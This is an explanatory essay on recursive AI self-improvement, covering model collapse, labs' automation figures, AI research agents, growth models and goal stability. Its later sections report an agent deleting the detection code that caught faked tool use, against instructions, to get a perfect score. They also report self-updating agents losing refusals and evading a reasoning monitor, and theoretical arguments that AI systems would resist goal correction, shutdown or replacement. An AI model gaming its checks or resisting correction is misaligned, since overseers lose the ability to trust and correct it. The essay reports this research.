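Keeping all the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, replacing the old data each time gives ten times the original error, while keeping all the data gives at most 1.55 times. With all the data kept, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. Newly generated data makes up only 1/n of the total by generation n, so each new batch of mistakes has less influence than the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

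The two papers therefore agree about what happens under each condition. Model collapse is a real danger for a loop that discards its original data, but a developer can avoid it by keeping that data. This does require a training set that grows with every generation, and it only stops the model from getting much worse. To get better, the loop still needs new information or a reliable way to select good outputs. Zhang and Li cite the risk of drift over repeated rounds as their reason for judging every edit on a fixed set of hidden problems. (Generated data can also carry traits from one model to another that no such test looks for.)

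### Helping to train a successor

A system can also help build a better model without changing its own weights, and in a weak sense this is already routine. The computer scientist John Thickstun says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, with Google's Gemini models proposing the changes, to speed up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini. The new version was 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the original routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering time for this kind of optimisation from months to days.

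Gemini thus helped train its successor slightly faster, but this feedback is weak. A 1% saving would shorten a 90-day training run by less than a day, and it would make the resulting model more capable only if Google used the spare computing power for more training. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

More recent systems have taken on larger parts of the process. In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document about the models does not mention this contribution.

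### The laboratories' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development. According to ABC News, this means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, while people supervise it. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the figure for February at under 1%. It acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in those ratings would affect the result.

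OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". According to ABC News, the company uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated "researcher" by March 2028. More than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

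Both companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work, while OpenAI claims that its systems have reached a level of ability, which doesn't show how much of its research they do.

AI can also do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, which can be consistent with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time. Progress would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require cutting the time in half. The calculation leaves out the human time needed to supervise the tasks Claude leads and any extra research that cheaper labour makes possible. It also does not show whether automation speeds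 up further automation.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

The laboratories' figures cover both routine and difficult tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested a harder part of the work: answering a research question when no automatic score measures the answer's quality.

The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not have memorised the answers or looked them up, because the papers were not yet public.

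Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. The human researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

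The agents' main weakness was research judgement. They started with ideas similar to those of the human authors, but rejected the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents eventually presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work.

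The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but this feedback did not fix the problem. None of the fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, which could have made them less receptive to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

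The rejections are compatible with the laboratories' figures, because an agent can complete a well-defined task that a person has chosen and still be poor at judging which tasks are worth doing. Agents have already outperformed human experts at some automatically scored tasks, such as making the training of small language models more efficient. How much the missing judgement would hold back a self-improvement loop depends on how much of AI progress comes from work that can be scored automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

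## What does a self-improvement loop need to keep going?

A self-improvement loop can make several real improvements and then stall. To continue, it needs enough knowledge of the system to find useful changes, a test that can still tell a better version from a worse one, and computing power for experiments. Each improvement must also speed up later research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that AI's help with AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

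### Knowledge of the system's own design

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. He suspected that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or better.

Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier that duplicates instructions without interpreting them, and a controller that runs both. The machine also carries a tape that describes all three parts. The copier duplicates the tape, the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The tape can also describe an extra part that plays no role in copying. The machine's descendants inherit any random change to that part's description,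 so natural selection can act on it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement in their work on introspection in language models. They define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own operation, which need not involve consciousness. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that such programs exist. Suppose a procedure simulates any given program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified program. The theorem implies that some program in effect applies this procedure to its own source code.

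Zhang and colleagues' "introspection threshold" conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a working part, a full description of itself, and a means of reading that description. Within their formal model, they prove that a self-contained program needs this structure to direct changes to every part of itself. They don't claim that the structure guarantees improvement, which still depends on the evaluator and on the changes the system tries.

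Practical loops can work without complete self-knowledge. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold without any description of its model's weights, and natural selection improves organisms that know nothing about their genes. Self-knowledge mainly speeds up the search by raising the share of proposed changes that help.

### What language models can report about themselves

Zhang and colleagues divide introspection into four abilities. The system must model its own processing, use that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and change itself to reduce the differences. They review published experiments and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable version of these abilities.

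Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model has special access to its own workings. In one that Zhang and colleagues review, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. This suggests that the first model used information that an outside observer lacked. But when Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar, the models predicted their own judgements no better than they predicted those of similar models. In a separate experiment, models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They could estimate another model's temperature just as well, though, so they may have inferred it from the text.

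Experiments on the networks' internal activity also give mixed results. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features inside a model that distinguish names it knows from names it doesn't, and altering these features changed how often the model made things up. Li and colleagues (2025) found that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Lindsey (2026) found that models' awareness of concepts in their own activity depended heavily on the prompt and on the layer of the network involved.

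A self-improving system needs to identify which weights cause an error, and a model that reports its confidence accurately may still be unable to do this. Measurement can partly make up for this. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiments chose an edit to its own weights by running itself and measuring its internal activity, much as an outside engineer would. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window, the amount of material it can process at once. The model therefore has to work from summaries, which may leave out whatever a change would damage.

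### A test that can still tell versions apart

A benchmark becomes less informative as the system approaches full marks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and each new version fixes a tenth of the remaining failures. If the current version solves 500 tasks, the next solves 550, and the gain is easy to notice. At 990, the next version solves only 991, while chance alone typically moves a score at that level by about three tasks. The loop can no longer reliably detect an improvement, even though each version still fixes the same share of the remaining failures.

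Harder tasks can keep a self-improvement loop going for a while, but somebody has to write them and know the answers. Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "Evaluation Problem". A loop that continues beyond human ability needs frequent, detailed feedback on general intelligence, at a level where people can no longer provide solutions for comparison. Human judges also work too slowly for a fast loop, and if they cannot follow a solution, they may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or a plausible mistake.

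The problem is less severe where checking is easier than solving. A mediocre chess player cannot tell from the moves which of two superhuman programs is better, but can have them play each other and count the wins. AlphaZero kept getting useful feedback this way because its opponent improved whenever it did. Genewein and colleagues suggest extending the idea to other contests between AI systems, or to loops in which one system sets problems for another. They do not know how to combine such tests into a practical measure of general intelligence.

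An open-ended goal such as scientific progress has no maximum score, but feedback on it is sparse and noisy. If it takes a year to find out whether a discovery holds up, a loop that depends on the answer has to wait a year, no matter how quickly the system thinks.

Models are not yet reliable enough to act as their own judges. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers, stops producing gains after a few rounds, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models often reason worse after revising their work without outside feedback. A newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves its evaluators alongside its agents. This can keep the test from becoming too easy, but something still has to establish that the new evaluators are better. (A test can also stay difficult while rewarding the wrong thing, which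 is a problem for the system's goals.)

### When does each improvement come faster than the last?

Even with a perfect test, the loop may slow down because improvements become harder to find. A simple model shows when this happens. It makes two assumptions:

- Software capability, A, equals the total research done so far, S, raised to the power r. In suitable units, A = S^r.
- AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and the pace of research is proportional to A.

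Capability here is closer to efficiency than to intelligence, so doubling it could mean running twice as many equally skilled AI researchers on the same computers. The two assumptions determine how long each doubling takes.

1. To double A, the loop must multiply S by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
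3. At every corresponding point, capability is twice as high, so research goes twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
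| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No physical system could do this, so one of the assumptions would fail first. When r is 0.5, the system still improves itself recursively, but the improvement soon becomes too slow to matter.

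### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubles about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), and the cost of running a model, which halves about every four months, including some savings from cheaper hardware. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

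Other work gives less reason for confidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above 1, and the data on research effort and software progress are poor. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), draws heavily on the same earlier estimates as Eth and Davidson, so it is not independent support for their conclusion.

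The answer depends heavily on how software progress is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measured rates. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply the following values of r, where r = log(software growth) ÷ log(effort growth).

| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
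| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 10 times | 2.1 |

The rates cover different parts of AI development, so they don't directly contradict one another. But they could imply anything from a loop that quickly fades to one that accelerates sharply. They also come from a period when both computing power and the number of researchers were growing, and r could be lower if the hardware stayed fixed.

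### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad (2024) when they say that continually rising growth rates are a strong assumption. As an example of diminishing returns, they also cite Bloom and colleagues (2020), who estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

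Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human researchers. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better software with more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, in just over a year a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost.

This shows that research effort could rise quickly, but faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The loop accelerates if effort grows faster than difficulty, and r already accounts for both. When r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find, but the loop still accelerates because the researchers have become twice as productive. Thorstad's premise can therefore be true without stopping the loop. It supports his conclusion only if returns are low enough to bring r below 1, now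 or later.

The gains from self-improvement could well fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part holds it back. If half the cost of training comes from a procedure that AI can optimise, removing that cost would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other half.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. Some evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version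 that people had already optimised heavily. The models' contributions were small, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

Others think plenty of easy improvements remain. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that individual laboratories improve their algorithms enough each year to get about four times as much from the same computing power. But human researchers found most of those gains, so the gains don't show that AI systems can find the next ones.

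### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The simple model assumes that more capable AI always produces proportionally more research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in this formula for research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

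K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ sets the relative importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the following table, K stays at 1, γ is one half, and only L increases.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
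| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

When σ is above 1, additional researchers can compensate for scarce computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. The loop then accelerates if r is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if r × (1 − γ) > 1, so r must exceed 2 in this example.

When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers cannot raise research effort past a fixed limit. Growth could still accelerate if every advance made the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because even a fixed group of human researchers could then have produced an explosion.

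Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily labour and computing can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used more of it per employee, and the size of this response gave a σ of 2.58. A version of the model that counts experiments near the scale of the largest current models gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

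The results differ because computing became cheaper each year, while experiments at the frontier cost more as the largest models grew. The 27 yearly observations are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes over time could distort both results, especially the second.

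A self-improvement loop depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed amount of hardware need not stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model, which leaves the number of frontier-scale experiments unchanged. AI researchers could overcome this limit by learning to extrapolate from smaller tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of the scale were just as informative, a laboratory could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one at full scale.

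Training time could also slow the loop. In the example with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes about two weeks, whereas training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training, but any improvement that requires a new model would still have to wait for that training to finish.

### Tasks that still need people

Abundant computing power would not remove every limit if some research tasks still required people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that a fixed human workforce, L, could then support:

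Maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily output from one task can replace output from another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, capacity can reach at most four times what the people could achieve alone. If AI can do 90%, the limit rises to 100 times.

Partial automation could therefore speed up research enormously before the work left to humans kept it from getting any faster. The research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing in AI agents could be such a limit, though nobody knows how much of the necessary work requires it.

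### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems can already produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. A partly automated loop could accelerate for a while, and even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because the loop could still slow down if r were low.

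They set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would also have to double, or grow by roughly 15% per point.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, especially since they think the engineers overestimated the effect.

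At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%. The next doubling would need twice as much research, so it would take about 1.35 times as long (2 ÷ 1.48). Progress would slow unless people supplied more labour or computing power.

But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Using engineers' productivity as the measure could overstate the loop's strength, though, because labour is only one input to research. In a July note, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

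The calculation also leaves out feedback through the economy. Better AI can earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the direct effect of AI on research, so the whole system could accelerate even if software improvement alone could not. They expect this feedback to work more slowly.

An acceleration could also be limited to tasks that machines can check. AI systems might rapidly get better at optimising training code, and use that skill to optimise the code further, while improving much more slowly at work with no clear score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other work if the systems happened to find, for example, a way for models to learn new tasks from very little data.

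## Would a system that rebuilds itself keep its original goals?

A self-improvement loop does not by itself preserve a system's goals. Selection keeps whatever the evaluator rewards, even when that differs from what the developers wanted. In recent experiments, agents that updated themselves to perform better often became less safe. A system that could foresee how a change would affect its goals would usually have a reason to protect them, but it might protect a mistaken goal. In current loops, the system's own preferences rarely decide which changes survive.

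Selection can move a system away from its developers' intentions even if the system has no preferences about its own future. A drive to protect its goals matters only if the system has such preferences and can act on them.

### Faster progress towards the wrong target

A better search can do more harm when the evaluator is flawed. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this in their model of adaptation, where an agent does best by choosing action a as often as a succeeds. Their results on speed assume that the evaluator has the correct value for this frequency. In their Theorem 5, it has the wrong value, so search and learning both move the agent towards a mistaken target.

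By its mistaken evaluator's measure, the agent improves at the same long-run rate as one with a correct evaluator, and making more variants still raises that rate. But its true growth regret, the growth it loses compared with ideal behaviour, never falls to zero and instead settles at the regret of pursuing the mistaken target.

Suppose action *a* succeeds 60% of the time, but the evaluator's target is 80%. The agent initially chooses *a* 40% of the time.

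| How often the agent chooses a | Regret by the evaluator's measure | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 60% | 0.092 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.105 |

The agent does improve at first, but its measured score keeps rising after it passes the best behaviour, so it continues and ends up worse off than when it started. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's simulations, learning alone would take about 35 generations to bring the agent within one percentage point of the wrong target. Adding one variant per generation cuts this to about nine, and adding ten cuts it to about five.

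The last part of the theorem is more encouraging. The population also contains a few individuals that already behave ideally and ignore the evaluator. Because real outcomes determine which individuals reproduce, their lineage eventually outnumbers the misdirected one. In the example above, a lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs about 88 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 65% instead of 80%, the error would do less harm in each generation, but the lineage would need about 1,700 generations to reach half.

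This correction works only if some surviving lineage never followed the evaluator and real outcomes affect survival. A developer who deletes every variant with a low benchmark score may meet neither condition.

### Raising the score by defeating the check

An experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* produced a clear case of this problem. Language models sometimes write text that looks like the output of a tool they never ran. For example, an agent might report that its tests had passed without running any. To detect this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the scaffold add special markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was faking tool use.

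They then had agents modify themselves to reduce the fault. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, so the agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault. Another agent scored lower, at 1.67, but made some real progress. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use, which made faked use easier to detect.

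A loop that selected agents only by their scores would have chosen the first agent, whether it had made the edit to cheat or by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the functions that scored them.

Researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms have long known about such behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that subverted their designers' intentions or exposed unknown bugs in their code. The legal scholar Peter Salib gives a similar example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Developers penalised game-playing programs for getting killed, expecting this to teach them to play well. Some programs instead found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they lost.

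### Safety behaviour that erodes as agents improve

In those cases, the search exploited a flaw in the score. An agent can also get better at its assigned task while losing a safety behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such harmful, unintended changes "misevolution". They tested agents that updated their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

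Two of the experiments measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after they improved at ordinary programming. In the memory experiment, an agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a 20-round search improved the steps an agent followed to write code. The experiments used different language models, which may be why the starting figures differ so much.

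| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests carried out, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

Neither experiment changed the model's weights. The improved workflow used a harmless-looking procedure that produced three solutions and combined them into a final answer. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, so when given a harmful request, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing messages. The preference for thorough code had improved the agent's ordinary work but also made its harmful work more effective.

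Shao and colleagues also studied a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60, its safety score had collapsed.

A more controlled version used memories written by hand and tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so in any of the cases.

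Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them, and checked their safety every ten steps. Safety declined over the 200 steps even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Before training, an agent that operated a computer avoided phishing sites and refused some harmful instructions, but afterwards it no longer did.

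The tool experiments are weaker evidence of erosion. Eight models created tools for one task and reused them in a second, security-sensitive task, and on average 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe. But some of the tools were insecure from the start, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the risk came from reuse rather than the models' ordinary tendency to write insecure code.

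Simple fixes restored only some of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level.

### Comparing an evolving agent with an unchanged twin

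If an agent becomes less safe after an update, the cause might be chance or something other than the update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each self-updating agent with a copy that cannot update itself. Both work as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files.

Each test begins with ordinary tasks, during which the self-updating agent can change its instructions, memory handling or tools. It receives feedback on whether it completed each task, but not on safety. Das and colleagues then stop the agent from updating itself and give both agents new tasks that they can complete safely. An agent that has learned to gather every relevant record for a medical appointment, for example, might later share too much with an employer.

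The self-updating agents completed 47.2% of these new tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the 720 final tests, while the twins never did. Das and colleagues kept rewriting the tests to find cases where the updated agent failed and its twin stayed safe, which partly explains why the twins showed no unsafe behavior. The safety results therefore do not estimate how often self-updating makes an agent unsafe.

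A better comparison includes every version of the tests that was tried. The self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the self-updating agent failed, and in 242 only its twin did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the headline figures suggest. The tests were also designed to provoke failures, so the risk in everyday use could be lower.

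The harmful updates were often small and useful at the time. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, though it should have hidden them by default. Other agents turned an instruction for a single task into a rule for all future tasks, which then overrode an earlier safety rule.

Some of these changes also appeared in the agents' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting. In one of the three models tested, the share of reasoning traces in which the agent overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. A program that monitored these traces caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools, because an agent can reason harmlessly and then call a tool with a hidden fault.

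These experiments show agents losing limits on how they pursue ordinary tasks, which can cause harm even without a new long-term goal. None of the experiments shows an agent adopting such a goal.

### Why a system might protect its goals

A more capable system might be able to predict these effects and refuse the changes that cause them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most such systems would try to protect their goals. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

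His argument depends on which goals a system uses to judge a change. Suppose a system's goal is to repair as many programs as possible, and someone offers to change that goal to writing as many lines of code as possible. The system expects to repair 100 programs if it refuses and 20 if it accepts. It would be satisfied with the new goal after the change, but it has to decide beforehand, while its goal is still to repair programs, so it refuses.

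The same reasoning favours changes that make the system better at its current goal, so Omohundro expected advanced systems to seek self-improvement and thought attempts to prevent it would fail. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a system whose designers made it feel nauseous whenever it changed its source code. It could avoid the nausea by building other agents to do the modified work, or by adding a new layer of software on top of its original code and changing only that layer.

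### Which agents would change their own goals?

Omohundro's argument assumes that a system foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. They consider idealised agents that choose actions to maximise a total of this form:

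Value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each u is the utility, from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns to one time step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9 and every step is worth 1, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function so that every situation is worth 1, whether or not it wins. Suppose the agent would average 0.6 per step if it kept playing properly. After the change it would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would earn no chess reward. Three types of agent would judge the command differently.

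| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming the change won't affect its later actions | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking account of how the change will affect its later actions | 6 | 0 |

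Only the realistic agent refuses to use the command. The hedonistic agent uses it because its future self will be fully satisfied, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no strategy is better by its own standard. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep its maximum score, and might be hard to shut down. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using the command and not using it, so it might change its goal by accident.

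Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best strategy for its original utility function, every version it actually becomes will also act optimally by that function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Designers do not need to penalise self-modification, because the agent already has a reason to avoid harmful changes.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. It also excludes cases where the outside world reacts to the agent's internal changes, and in some of those cases changing a goal could help the agent. For instance, a blackmailer who could see that a system had rewritten itself to hate giving in to threats would have little reason to threaten it. The theorem also doesn't rule out reward tampering. The realistic chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might alter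 the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The stability that would keep a self-improving system from drifting away from a good goal would also make a bad goal harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers had planned for the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent might remove its own ability to learn.

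### Salib's argument that an AI would refuse to improve itself

A system that tries to protect its goals may have reason to avoid some kinds of self-improvement altogether. Salib argues that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a highly capable AI would threaten humans. When he writes of an AI's fears, he means only that it would act as if it had them.

His argument runs as follows.

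1. A highly capable system can pursue almost any goal, and for most goals it benefits from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
2. A more capable system with different goals could therefore outcompete or destroy the system that built it.
3. The original system cannot be sure of giving its successor the same goals.
4. If the original understands this, it will not build the successor or turn itself into it.

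The third step may seem surprising, since software is easy to copy. One difficulty is that a goal can refer to the system that holds it. If a system's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will try to maximise its own output instead, and the two systems will compete for metal.

Sharing a single measure of success would avoid this competition but might still not give both systems the same goal. Training can teach a system to pursue something that was merely correlated with reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarce during training. When researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, including the useless ones.

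In Salib's paper-clip example, the original system might have learned to value bending metal into clips. A successor trained with the same rewards might learn to value casting clips instead, because casting is more efficient. The successor is better by the developers' measure, but by the original's goal it wastes metal. The original can't simply copy its learned goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

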